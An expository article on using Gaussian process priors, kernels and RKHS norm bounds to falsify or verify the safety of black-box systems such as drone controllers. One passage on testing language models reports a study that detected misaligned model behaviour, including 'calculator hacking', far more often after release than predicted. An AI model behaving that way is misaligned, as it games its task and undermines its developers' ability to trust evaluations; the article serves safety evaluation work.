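# Gaussian process priors in the search for adversarial inputs: what smoothness assumptions let a tester prove

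## Testing a system whose inputs cannot all be tried

Gaussian process testing is a family of methods for checking the safety of a system that a tester can run but cannot fully analyse. For example, an engineer testing a drone's flight controller can simulate only some combinations of wind, payload and sensor error, and must infer how it behaves in the rest. The engineer gives each run a safety score, which is positive if the run met the specification and zero or negative if it did not. The engineer then uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to express how smoothly they expect the score to vary between inputs. If the score is that smooth, a limited number of runs can either find a failure or establish, with a stated probability of error, that no input in a given set causes one. The mathematics comes from statistics and Bayesian optimization, a technique for finding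 the lowest point of a function when each evaluation takes a lot of time or resources. Robotics and control engineers were applying it to safety testing by the late 2010s.

The system under test is usually a black box. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use that term for any system whose internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. By their account, a small neural network may not count as a black box, because engineers can analyse its weights and prove things about it, but a network with millions or billions of weights generally does. The tester picks an input w from some set W, runs the system and observes the result. An input can be anything that varies from run to run, such as the friction of a road surface, the errors of a sensor over a hundred time steps, or the text of a prompt.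 Realistic simulations can be slow and costly, so the number of runs is limited.

The goal of those runs may be falsification or verification. Falsification is the search for a counterexample, an input whose safety score is zero or negative. (Much of the literature calls this an adversarial input, even when nobody chose it with bad intent.) Verification means showing that every input in W has a positive score. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), who stress-test collision-avoidance software for ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, likewise write that falsification looks for violations and does not prove that the system is correct. One counterexample proves that the system is not safe on all of W, but a search that finds none does not settle whether it is. In *PART-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) described what to conclude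 from such a search as an important open question for nearly all search-based testing. They regarded the lack of an answer as a major reason why certification procedures could not use these searches.

### From a rule to a number

Specifications usually start as rules in words or logic, which a run either obeys or breaks. A yes-or-no result gives a search little guidance, because a run that nearly crashed and a run that was never in danger both pass. Engineers therefore use the rule to score each run with a real number whose sign shows whether the run passed and whose size measures the margin.

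The translation first gives a score to each predicate, or elementary condition, in the rule. "Height below 3 m" becomes 3 − h, which is positive exactly when the height h is under 3. Logical connectives then become operations on these scores. "A and B" takes the smaller of the two scores, because both conditions have to hold. "A or B" takes the larger, because only one has to hold. "Not A" flips the sign of A's score.

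Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, illustrate this with a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, that must stay below 3 m when its battery is below 30%. In logic, "if A, then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so the rule becomes "battery at least 30%, or height below 3 m". Its score is max(b − 0.3, 3 − h), where b is the battery level as a fraction and h is the height in metres.

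| Battery | Height | b − 0.3 | 3 − h | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 m | 0.2 | −2 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 2 m | −0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 5 m | −0.1 | −2 | −0.1 |
| 29% | 50 m | −0.01 | −47 | −0.01 |

The first two flights obey the rule and the last two break it. The rule has to hold at every instant of a flight, so the flight's score is its lowest score at any moment. Ghosh and colleagues count a score of exactly zero as a failure because they think a safety guarantee should take the pessimistic reading.

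The last two rows of the table show a weakness of the method. The drone at 50 m gets the milder failing score because its battery is only one percentage point too low and "or" keeps the larger number. The score also depends on the units, so with the battery in percentage points, the first flight would score 20 instead of 0.2. Corso and colleagues note that quantities with large numerical values can dominate a score of this kind, and that rescaling them requires ranges that the tester may not know. Changing the units cannot change the sign of a score, so it does not affect whether a run passes or fails. But the magnitudes, which a Gaussian process uses, are less reliable.

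### What a finite set of tests leaves open

A function small enough to check with a pocket calculator makes the difficulty concrete. Its source is again the paper of Ghosh and colleagues. There is one input, w, between 0 and 10, and the safety score is

max(sin w + 0.65, cos w + 0.65).

As a specification, this is two predicates joined by "or", so a run fails only if both are zero or negative. The sine predicate fails for w between about 3.849 and 5.576, and the cosine predicate between about 2.278 and 4.005. Both fail only between 3.849 and 4.005, about 1.6% of the range. The lowest score there is only −0.057, at w = 3.927, where the sine and cosine curves cross and the graph has a sharp corner.

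Suppose a tester who cannot see the formula tries the ten inputs 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, ..., 9.5. All ten scores are positive, and the lowest is 0.299, at 3.5. A tester who tried whole numbers instead would, purely by luck, have found a counterexample at w = 4, where the score is −0.004. The first tester's ten results fit the true function, but they fit a function that is positive everywhere equally well.

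Without further assumptions, a finite set of positive test scores cannot prove that the score is positive at any untried input. For any such input, there are two functions that match all the observed scores, one positive there and the other negative. Requiring continuity does not help, since a continuous function can drop below zero and rise again between two tests, however close together they are. Choosing each test based on previous results does not help either, because both functions return the same scores on those tests, so any fixed strategy runs the same tests on both and reaches the same conclusion.

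Baritompa and Stephens (1996), in *Global optimization requires global information*, proved limits of this kind for algorithms that look for a function's lowest point. A deterministic algorithm with no global information about the function can find the optimum value only if it samples a dense set, meaning one that comes arbitrarily close to every point of the domain. Adding randomness does not remove the limitation, and for some functions the probability of success is arbitrarily small. Finding the lowest safety score is a problem of this type, and a finite set of tests is never dense in a continuous range of inputs.

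The global information needed can be quite modest, however. Neither the sine nor the cosine ever has a slope steeper than 1, so the larger of the two doesn't either. A tester who knew only this could conclude from a score of 0.299 at w = 3.5 that the score is positive at every input less than 0.299 away. The same reasoning turns the ten tests above, which were uninformative on their own, into a proof that the system passes on all but 2.6% of the range. The remaining stretch, from about 3.80 to 4.06, contains the true failure interval, and an eleventh test in the middle of it finds the counterexample. If the assumption about the slope were false, the proof would be worthless, and the tester could not tell from the ten scores.

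### What random tests can bound

Random testing requires no assumption about smoothness. The tester draws inputs independently from a probability distribution and uses the results to reach a conclusion about the failure rate, which is the probability that an input from that distribution causes a failure.

If the failure rate is p, the probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). This is at most δ whenever p is at least ln(1/δ)/n. A tester who sees n clean tests can therefore state, with confidence 1 − δ, that the failure rate is below ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is ln 20, or about 3, so 3,000 clean tests put the rate under 0.1%. Doctors have long used the same rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that a complication absent from n operations may still have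 a risk of up to 3/n.

Using (1 − p)ⁿ itself rather than the exponential approximation, a tester needs 29 clean tests to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Each tenfold reduction in the rate takes about ten times as many tests. A poor choice of inequality can increase the number far more. Corso and colleagues state the zero-failure case through Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound on averages, in the form 2e^(−2np²). For a rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence, that form requires about 1.8 million clean tests, about six hundred times as many as the direct calculation.

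For the sine-cosine function, with inputs drawn uniformly from 0 to 10, the failure rate is 1.56%. Ten random tests have about a 15% chance of finding the failure, and the tester needs about 190 for a 95% chance. Even if 3,000 tests of a similar function found no failures, it could still fail on an interval of width 0.01. The bound limits how large the set of counterexamples can be, as measured by the sampling distribution, but it can never show that the set is empty.

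How much that matters depends on how often the system will run and on who chooses the inputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets for language models typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure rate just under 0.1% is compatible with 3,000 clean tests, yet at a billion queries a day it produces close to a million failures. A small clean sample is weak evidence even about the rate. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, that produces no harmful responses. That result is 0.77 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%, so it changes the odds between the two rates only slightly.

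A developer with records of real use can test larger samples. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. Because the conversations are a representative sample, coverage depends largely on sample size, though testers must still recognize misbehaviour in the replies. They set a threshold of about 0.003% for detecting new kinds of misaligned behaviour; by the zero-failure bound, ruling out a rate that low takes about 100,000 tests without a failure. The predictions also depend heavily on how closely the test matches real use. One misbehaviour, which they call calculator hacking, was 21 times as frequent after release as the simulation had predicted, mainly, it seems, because the simulated environment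 differed from the production one.

The simple bound also assumes that the tester fixed n beforehand, but developers tend to look at results as they arrive, repair what they find and stop when satisfied. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give a bound that stays valid whenever the developer chooses to stop. It limits the probability that the next run will show a kind of failure that no earlier run has shown, so it remains useful when testing does find failures. Like the simple bound, it limits only a probability under the deployment distribution, so a new kind of failure may still exist even when the bound is very low.

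A tester can waste fewer tests than random testing does by steering them towards inputs that look dangerous, but the share of tests that fail then no longer estimates the probability of failure. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, stress that a failure probability depends on both the model and the chosen distribution of inputs. They point out that automated red teaming shifts this distribution towards prompts that succeed, so it finds severe failures without measuring how probable they are. Their own method also directs sampling towards severe cases, but it keeps track of the probabilities and so can still estimate the failure rate. Sampling alone, however careful, cannot prove the stronger claim that no input in W fails. To prove that, the tester has to assume something that connects the score at one input with the score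 at another.

### A Gaussian process as the tester's model

A limit on the slope is one way to connect the scores at different inputs, but it is rigid, and the tester seldom knows what the limit should be. A Gaussian process (GP) offers a graded connection. The tester treats the unknown scores as random variables and assumes that the scores at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, the many-variable form of the bell curve. The GP is the tester's model of how the safety score varies, not the system being tested.

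Two ingredients specify the distribution before any test. The prior mean is the expected score at each input, which testers commonly set to zero for lack of better knowledge. The kernel, k(w, w′), gives the covariance between the scores at inputs w and w′, that is, how strongly the two scores move together. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(w, w′) = exp(−(w − w′)² / 2ℓ²).

The length-scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can be while the score at one still helps predict the score at the other. With ℓ = 1 and a prior standard deviation of 1 at every input, the correlation between two scores is 0.607 at distance 1, 0.135 at distance 2 and 0.011 at distance 3. Many GP-based guarantees assume that the function is fixed rather than random and that its RKHS norm, a measure of how large and rough it is relative to the kernel, is bounded.

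After n tests at inputs w₁, …, wₙ with observed scores yₙ, the rules of conditional probability give a new Gaussian distribution for the score at any input w. Its mean and variance are

mₙ(w) = kₙ(w)ᵀ (Kₙ + σ²I)⁻¹ yₙ

σₙ²(w) = k(w, w) − kₙ(w)ᵀ (Kₙ + σ²I)⁻¹ kₙ(w).

Here kₙ(w) is the list of covariances between w and each tested input, Kₙ is the n-by-n table of covariances among the tested inputs, σ² is the variance of random noise in the measured scores, and I is the identity matrix. The posterior mean mₙ(w) is a weighted sum of the observed scores, with more weight on tests close to w. The posterior standard deviation σₙ(w) starts at its prior value and shrinks as tests accumulate near w. Because the observed scores do not appear in the second formula, the tester's uncertainty depends only on where the tests were, provided the kernel and noise level are fixed. A result that is very implausible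 under the prior therefore reduces the standard deviation as much as a result at the same input that fits the prior.

Suppose that ℓ = 1, the scores are free of noise, and the system scored 1 at both input 0 and input 2. Input 1 is untested. Its covariance with each tested input is e^(−1/2) = 0.607, and the covariance between the two tested inputs is e^(−2) = 0.135. Input 1 is equally far from both tested inputs, so their scores receive the same weight, 0.607/(1 + 0.135) = 0.534. The posterior mean at input 1 is 0.534 + 0.534 = 1.068. The posterior variance is 1 − 2 × 0.607 × 0.534 = 0.352, so the standard deviation is 0.593.

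The mean at input 1 is higher than either observed score. Under the prior, scores average zero and those at inputs a distance of 2 apart are nearly independent, so the most likely explanation for two high scores is a single hump that peaks between them. The uncertainty at input 1 is still considerable. Two standard deviations below the mean is −0.118, and under the model there is a 3.6% probability that input 1 is a counterexample. The two tests provide almost no information about input 5, which is three length-scales from the nearest test and has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1.00 to two decimal places.

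With a length-scale of 2 and the same two scores, the mean at input 1 becomes 1.099 and the standard deviation falls to 0.175. Two standard deviations below the mean is now 0.75, which is well above zero. The observed scores are only 1.6 times as probable under the longer length-scale as under the shorter one. That is far too little to decide between them, so the tester needs a reason beyond these two runs to prefer one.

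## What a kernel assumes about the system's behaviour

The shape of the kernel also affects what two clean tests imply, even at a fixed length-scale. The main alternatives to the squared-exponential kernel are the Matérn kernels, a family with an extra parameter ν that controls smoothness. As ν increases, they approach the squared-exponential kernel. The table repeats the earlier calculation for four kernels. Each prediction is for the untested input 1, given noise-free scores of 1 at inputs 0 and 2 and a length-scale ℓ of 1. In the formulas, r is the distance between two inputs divided by ℓ.

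| Kernel | Formula | Functions drawn from the prior | Mean at input 1 | Standard deviation | Probability of a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | e^(−r²/2) | infinitely differentiable | 1.07 | 0.59 | 3.6% |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | (1 + √5r + 5r²/3)e^(−√5r) | twice differentiable | 0.92 | 0.72 | 10% |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | (1 + √3r)e^(−√3r) | once differentiable | 0.85 | 0.77 | 13% |
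| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | e^(−r) | continuous, not differentiable | 0.65 | 0.87 | 23% |

The data are the same in every row, yet the probability that input 1 is a counterexample varies by a factor of six. A tester who accepts a software package's default kernel is therefore making a substantial assumption about the system. The default in the popular packages GPy and scikit-learn is the squared-exponential, or Gaussian, kernel. Karvonen and Oates (2026) criticize this choice in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*.

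### Three ways to assume that the score is regular

The choice of kernel does not fully determine what the tester assumes about f, the function that gives the safety score at each input. Guarantees in this field rest on one of three assumptions about f, which are easy to confuse because two of them use the same kernel and the same formulas for the posterior mean and standard deviation.

The random-draw assumption treats f as a random function drawn from the GP prior, so probabilities are over possible systems. A 95% guarantee for a region means that, weighted by probability, 95% of the functions that the prior could have produced and that fit the observed scores are positive throughout the region.

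Under the norm-bound assumption, f is a fixed but unknown function. It belongs to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a set of functions built from the kernel, and its norm in that space is at most a number B. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) explains that the probability in a guarantee based on this assumption comes from the process that generates the data, for example from measurement noise. A 95% guarantee means that if the tester repeated the whole series of noisy tests on the same system many times, the bounds would be correct in at least 95% of the repetitions. Without noise, the bounds hold with certainty.

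The Lipschitz assumption, which involves no kernel, is that |f(w) − f(w′)| ≤ L·d(w, w′) for every pair of inputs, where d is the distance between them and L is a number the tester knows. Combining this slope limit with ten otherwise uninformative tests of the sine-cosine function gave a proof for most of the range. Conclusions drawn from the assumption are also certain when the scores are noise-free.

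A tester certifying a particular controller will often want a guarantee about that controller, which was not drawn at random from a population. The norm-bound and Lipschitz assumptions support such a guarantee. Under the random-draw assumption, the probability expresses the tester's belief, so the guarantee is only as good as the prior. However, Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, prefer the random-draw assumption because norm-based bounds depend on constants that are very difficult to calculate, and because the RKHS is small compared with the range of functions the prior covers. Fiedler and colleagues also regard the norm bound B as very hard to obtain, but they designed a search method whose safety depends on a Lipschitz constant instead.

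### How the norm measures size and roughness

The RKHS norm has a simple formula for functions that are weighted sums of finitely many copies of the kernel. If

f(w) = a₁k(w, x₁) + … + aₙk(w, xₙ),

then the squared norm is the double sum

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The RKHS contains all such sums and their limits. A copy of any kernel in the table is a bump of height 1 and has norm 1. Doubling a function doubles its norm, and a function that changes quickly has a larger norm than an equally tall one that changes slowly.

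The posterior mean is a sum of this kind. When the scores are free of noise, it has the smallest norm of all the functions in the RKHS that pass through them, a fact that Dette and Zhigljavsky (2021), in *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problem*, use. Its squared norm is yₙᵀKₙ⁻¹yₙ, where yₙ is the list of scores and Kₙ the table of covariances between the tested inputs. The tester can therefore calculate the smallest norm that is compatible with any set of scores. For a score that falls from 1 to −1 between two inputs, it is √(2/(1 − k)), where k is the kernel's value for the pair. With a length-scale of 1, this gives:

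| Distance over which the score falls from 1 to −1 | Squared-exponential | Matérn, ν = 3/2 | Matérn, ν = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.97 | 1.78 |
| 0.1 | 20.0 | 12.2 | 4.58 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 116 | 14.2 |

A bound B on the function's norm rules out hidden failures by limiting how sharply the function can fall between nearby inputs. With B = 10, the squared-exponential kernel rules out a fall from 1 to −1 over any distance shorter than 0.2, while the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 rules it out only over distances shorter than 0.02.

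The same reasoning shows when a norm bound implies a Lipschitz constant. For all these kernels, |f(w) − f(w′)| is at most ‖f‖ times √(2 − 2k(w, w′)). With the squared-exponential kernel, this second factor is never more than the distance divided by ℓ, so a norm of at most B implies a Lipschitz constant of B/ℓ. With the Matérn kernel at ν = 3/2, the constant is √3B/ℓ. At ν = 1/2 the norm bound implies no Lipschitz constant, because for nearby inputs the factor shrinks only as fast as the square root of the distance. For the smooth kernels, a Lipschitz constant does not imply a norm bound, because a function with a limited slope can have a corner, and a function with finite norm cannot.

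The difference between kernels also shows up when f is split into sine waves of different frequencies. The squared norm is the sum of the waves' squared amplitudes, each multiplied by a weight that increases with frequency. In one dimension with ℓ = 1, a wave of angular frequency 10 (a period of 0.63) has 101 times the weight of the slowest variation if ν = 1/2, and about 1,200 times if ν = 3/2. With the squared-exponential kernel, the factor is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

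For Matérn kernels the weights grow only as a power of the frequency, which leads to a more familiar description of the norm. As Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, set out, it is equivalent, up to constant factors, to a Sobolev norm of order s = ν + d/2, where d is the number of input dimensions. When s is a whole number, the squared Sobolev norm is the integral of f² plus the integrals of the squares of all its derivatives up to order s. These are weak derivatives, which can exist even if the function has a few corners. A function belongs to the Matérn space if all these integrals are finite. For ν = 1/2 in one dimension, the order is 1, and on an interval from a to b the exact formula is

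‖f‖² = ½[f(a)² + f(b)²] + (1/2ℓ)∫f² dw + (ℓ/2)∫(f′)² dw.

### Why a random draw has infinite norm

For every one of these kernels, a function drawn from the prior has infinite norm in the RKHS of the same kernel with probability 1.

Suppose f is drawn from the zero-mean prior and the tester measures it without noise at n different inputs. The squared norm of f is at least yₙᵀKₙ⁻¹yₙ, where yₙ is the vector of measured scores and Kₙ is their covariance matrix. This lower bound is a sum of n independent squared standard normal variables, so its mean is n. Each new test adds another such term and the sum grows without limit, so f cannot have a finite norm. The smallest norm compatible with the scores is typically about 10 after 100 tests and about 100 after 10,000 tests.

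If f instead has an RKHS norm of at most B, then yₙᵀKₙ⁻¹yₙ never exceeds B², however many tests there are. Dette and Zhigljavsky describe how this affects a tester who estimates the prior's overall variance as yₙᵀKₙ⁻¹yₙ/n. As tests fill the input range, the estimate converges to the true variance if f is a draw from the prior, and to zero if f is in the RKHS. The two assumptions thus describe different functions, and a tester cannot justify a norm bound by arguing that the system looks like a typical draw.

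The difference in smoothness between draws from a Gaussian process prior and members of the kernel's RKHS depends on the kernel and the number of inputs, d. Kanagawa and colleagues show that draws from a Matérn prior have Sobolev smoothness up to, but not including, ν, whereas the RKHS requires ν + d/2. The gap is half a derivative with one input and five derivatives with ten. Two testers who use the same kernel on the same simulator may therefore make very different assumptions if one treats the system's behaviour as a draw from the prior and the other treats it as a member of the RKHS. For the squared-exponential kernel, draws have infinite RKHS norm, but they are infinitely differentiable, like members of the RKHS, and have very similar properties.

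### Which functions the spaces contain

A constant is the smoothest function there is, so it may come as a surprise that the squared-exponential space contains no constant except zero. Minh (2012), in *Further properties of Gaussian Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, gives a formula that makes this easy to check on an interval. Write the function as

f(w) = e^(−w²/2ℓ²)(c₀ + c₁w + c₂w² + …).

The squared norm of f is then the sum of j!·ℓ^(2j)·cⱼ² over all j, and f belongs to the space only if this sum is finite. For f = 1, the bracketed series must equal e^(w²/2ℓ²). Its odd coefficients are zero, and the even ones contribute 1, 1/2, 3/8, 5/16 and so on to the sum. These terms shrink roughly like one over the square root of their position, which is too slow for the sum to be finite. The length-scale cancels out of every term, so f = 1 is outside the space for every ℓ.

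Minh had already proved in 2010 that the squared-exponential space contains no nonzero polynomial either. The sine is not in the space, for a reason that also rules out constants and polynomials. Every function in the space is analytic, so its values on any short interval determine it everywhere. Dette and Zhigljavsky add that every function in the space must also approach zero far away. The only analytic continuation of a sine beyond the interval is the sine itself, which never fades to zero.

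Changing a pass mark can therefore take a score out of the space. If a drone's height limit rises from 3 m to 4 m, the score 3 − h becomes 4 − h, which is 1 higher everywhere. If both scores belonged to the space, so would their difference, the constant function 1, which the space does not contain. *Compressed Empirical Measures (in finite dimensions)* (2022) describes how adding a constant to the kernel adds the constant functions to its space, and *Determinantal Point Processes Implicitly Regularize Semi-parametric Regression Problems* (2020) combines the kernel with separate polynomial terms to fit a function with a linear trend. Matérn spaces on a bounded interval already contain constants, polynomials and sines, because all derivatives of these functions have finite integrals there.

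The sine-cosine function has three corners between 0 and 10, including one at its lowest point. To belong to the kernel's function space for ν = 1/2, a function only needs finite squared integrals for itself and its slope. The sine-cosine function meets this condition because its slope is never steeper than 1. With ℓ = 1, the formula for the interval gives a squared norm of 11.8, or a norm of 3.43. A tester who assumed B = 4 would therefore be right, but B = 3 would be too low.

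For ν = 3/2 the order is 2, so the integral of the squared second derivative must also be finite. At each corner, the slope jumps from −0.707 to 0.707. If the corner were rounded off over a width h, the second derivative there would be about 1.41/h, and the integral of its square would be 2/h. This grows without limit as h shrinks to zero, so the function with its true corners is not in the space. The squared-exponential space also excludes it, because all functions in that space are analytic and therefore have no corners.

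The random-draw assumption does not fit this function any better. The function has points without a derivative, so it is too rough to be a draw from the squared-exponential prior or from the Matérn priors with ν = 3/2 and 5/2. It is also too smooth to be a draw from the Matérn prior with ν = 1/2, whose draws are jagged everywhere. *Small Sample Spaces for Gaussian Processes* (2021) contains a similar example, in which constant functions are too regular to be draws and higher powers of the input are too irregular.

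Jumps are a more serious problem than corners because changing ν cannot help. A step function falls by a fixed amount over arbitrarily short distances, and in every column of the table above, the required norm grows without limit as the distance shrinks. No space with a continuous kernel contains a step function.

Adding inputs makes the norm-bound assumption stricter. With three inputs, such as wind, payload and sensor error, the space for ν = 1/2 has order 2, so it excludes functions with corners along a surface. Every Matérn kernel's space excludes these functions in three or more dimensions, because their Sobolev smoothness is below 3/2 and the order of the space is always greater than d/2. The smoothness of random draws depends only on ν, so adding inputs does not make the random-draw assumption stricter in the same way.

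### Where a simulator produces corners and jumps

Part of the roughness comes from the scoring rule. "Or" and "and" can each produce a corner wherever two predicates tie, and with several inputs the ties usually form a surface. Scoring a flight by its worst moment adds a corner wherever that moment switches from one part of the flight to another. Even a smooth simulator can therefore produce a score outside the smooth spaces.

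The controller can also add corners and jumps to the score. Suppose that a drone's motors compensate fully for wind until they reach maximum thrust, after which the drone drifts in proportion to the extra wind. The drone's distance from an obstacle, as a function of wind speed, then has a corner at the speed where the motors reach their limit. Now suppose that a car brakes when its detector is at least 50% confident that there is a pedestrian ahead. As fog thickens, the confidence may fall from 50.1% to 49.9%, and the car, which had been stopping with metres to spare, does not brake at all, so the score jumps from safe to unsafe.

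Contact between objects can have either effect. A wheel that barely clears a kerb and one that barely clips it may follow quite different paths afterwards. A score can also be continuous and still fail the tests in this section. Without air resistance, a package dropped from height h lands at speed √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The slope of this function is infinite at h = 0, so no Lipschitz constant exists on a range that starts there. The integral of the squared slope is also infinite, which excludes the function even from the space for ν = 1/2 in one dimension.

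### The case for smooth priors

A kernel can still be useful when the true score lies outside its RKHS, because functions in the space may come very close to it. All the kernels in this section are universal, meaning that on a closed and bounded set of inputs, the RKHS contains functions that approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, at every input at once. A tester could therefore assume only that the true score is within 0.01 of some function with norm at most B, and treat the 0.01 as a safety margin. Universality does not extend to functions with jumps, and Karvonen and Oates point out that it is little help in choosing a kernel, since every commonly used kernel has it. Kernels differ in how large a norm the approximation needs.

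A function with a small norm can approximate a constant closely. On the range from 0 to 10, a very wide bump, e^(−μ(w − 5)²/2) with a small μ, is nearly flat. Another of Minh's formulas gives its squared norm in the squared-exponential space with ℓ = 1 as 1/√(μ(2 − μ)). A bump within 10% of the constant 1 across the range has a norm of 2.8, one within 1% has a norm of 5.0, and one within 0.1% has a norm of 8.9.

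With a Matérn kernel, a function of moderate norm can closely approximate one with corners. If ν = 3/2 and ℓ = 1, rounding off the three corners of the sine-cosine function gives an approximation within 0.01 of it, with a norm of about 3.9. Reducing the error to 0.001 raises the norm to about 7.8. The function's lowest score is −0.057, so an error of 0.01 would not hide the failure. With the squared-exponential kernel, the norm needed to imitate a corner grows faster than any power of the required precision, because sharp features need high frequencies, which the norm weights very heavily. *Estimating the Approximation Error in Learning Theory* contains a general theorem about this trade-off. If a function is somewhat less regular than the functions in the space, the approximation error shrinks as a power of the norm allowed, and the less regular the function, the smaller the power.

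A strong assumption lets the tester learn more from each test. A bound by Karvonen and Oates implies that if ten noise-free tests lie anywhere in an interval one length-scale long, the squared-exponential kernel gives a posterior standard deviation of at most 0.024 throughout the interval, even if all ten tests are in the first hundredth of it. With the same crowded tests, the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 still gives a standard deviation of 0.93 at the far end. The squared-exponential kernel's confidence is justified if the score really is analytic, because its behaviour on a short stretch then determines the rest, but not if the score has a threshold in the untested part.

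Karvonen and Oates conclude that testers should use the squared-exponential kernel only when they have compelling reasons to believe the function is extremely smooth. Otherwise, they consider a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 or 5/2 a reasonable default. They concede that the squared-exponential kernel often works, and that it is much less dangerous when the model includes measurement noise. Numerical studies by Dette and Zhigljavsky suggest that, with realistic numbers of tests, the kernel's smoothness matters much more for the uncertainty estimates than whether the function is formally in the RKHS.

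A tester can also remove some of the roughness before choosing a kernel. Ghosh and colleagues place a separate GP on each predicate and combine the predictions afterwards, so no GP has to model the corners that "and" and "or" create. In the sine-cosine example, each GP models only a smooth wave. Corners and jumps from the controller or from contacts remain, because they are already in the predicates.

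## Error bounds that hold at every input at once

A kernel and a set of test scores give the tester a posterior mean mₙ(w) and a posterior standard deviation σₙ(w) at every untested input w. Common limits on the score are two standard deviations either side of the mean. If the prior is right, the score at any one input has a 2.3% chance of being below the lower limit.

A lower limit that holds with probability 0.977 at each input is too weak for verification, because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of inputs. Suppose the limit is just above zero at 100 inputs that are far enough apart for their scores to be nearly independent. The chance that all 100 scores are above their limits is about 0.977¹⁰⁰, or 10%. A tester who declared all 100 inputs safe would probably be wrong, and a continuous range has infinitely many inputs.

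Choosing tests based on earlier results can also introduce errors. Suppose a noisy simulator's average score at some input is 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The tester keeps the first measurement if it is positive, and otherwise measures again and averages the two. The estimate is about 0.2 on average, because the second measurement partly offsets unlucky low results, while lucky high ones are kept as they are. Checking the limits after every run also creates more chances for one of them to be wrong.

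The 2.3% is, moreover, a probability under the prior, not one about the particular controller being tested. Fiedler and colleagues likewise note that the posterior variance measures uncertainty only one input at a time. Verification needs a confidence band, which for a fixed score function f means

P( |f(w) − mₙ(w)| ≤ βₙσₙ(w) for every w in W and every n ) ≥ 1 − δ.

δ is the probability of error that the tester accepts. The common bands for a fixed f all have this form and differ only in the multiplier βₙ, which replaces the 2 in "two standard deviations".

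### Without noise, the norm bound is enough

If the scores are free of noise and the RKHS norm of f is at most B, the multiplier is B, and no probability is involved. The proof uses the RKHS's inner product ⟨f, g⟩, which works like the dot product of two vectors and gives the norm through ‖f‖² = ⟨f, f⟩. The defining feature of an RKHS is the reproducing property, f(w) = ⟨f, k(w, ·)⟩, where k(w, ·) is the copy of the kernel centred at w.

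The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the observed scores, c₁f(w₁) + … + cₙf(wₙ), with weights that depend on w but not on the scores. Applying the reproducing property to each term gives

f(w) − mₙ(w) = ⟨f, k(w, ·) − Σᵢ cᵢk(wᵢ, ·)⟩.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms. The norm of f is at most B. Writing out the norm of the other function with the double-sum formula gives the square root of k(w, w) − kₙ(w)ᵀKₙ⁻¹kₙ(w), which is exactly σₙ(w). Therefore

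|f(w) − mₙ(w)| ≤ Bσₙ(w).

The same f and B appear for every w, so the inequality holds at every input at once. It also holds however the tester chose the tests. Bounds of this kind are much older than their use in safety testing. As Lederer and colleagues note in their 2021 paper, the noise-free posterior standard deviation is the "power function" of interpolation theory, where the classical error bounds date from the early 1990s.

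The tester can improve on this bound by using the scores. The difference f − mₙ is zero at every tested input, and by the reproducing property this makes it orthogonal to mₙ, which is a sum of kernel copies centred at those inputs. Pythagoras's theorem then gives ‖f‖² = ‖mₙ‖² + ‖f − mₙ‖². Fitting the observed scores has already used up part of the permitted norm, and only the rest is available for surprises between the tests:

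|f(w) − mₙ(w)| ≤ √(B² − ‖mₙ‖²) σₙ(w).

The earlier two-test example shows how much the error bound depends on B. With a squared-exponential kernel, a length-scale of 1 and scores of 1 at inputs 0 and 2, the mean at input 1 is 1.068 and the standard deviation is 0.593. The squared norm of the posterior mean is 2/(1 + 0.135) = 1.76.

| Norm bound B | Lower limit at input 1, plain bound | Lower limit at input 1, sharper bound |
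|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| 2 | −0.12 | 0.18 |
| 3 | −0.71 | −0.53 |

With the plain bound, the tester can verify input 1 if B is 1.5 but not if it is 2. The sharper bound lets the tester verify it if B is 2 but not if it is 3. Every row uses the same two scores, and only the assumption differs. The plain limit for B = 2 is also the "two standard deviations" limit from the earlier calculation. Under the norm-bound assumption, provably no permitted function goes below this limit, whereas under the prior the score had a 2.3% chance of doing so.

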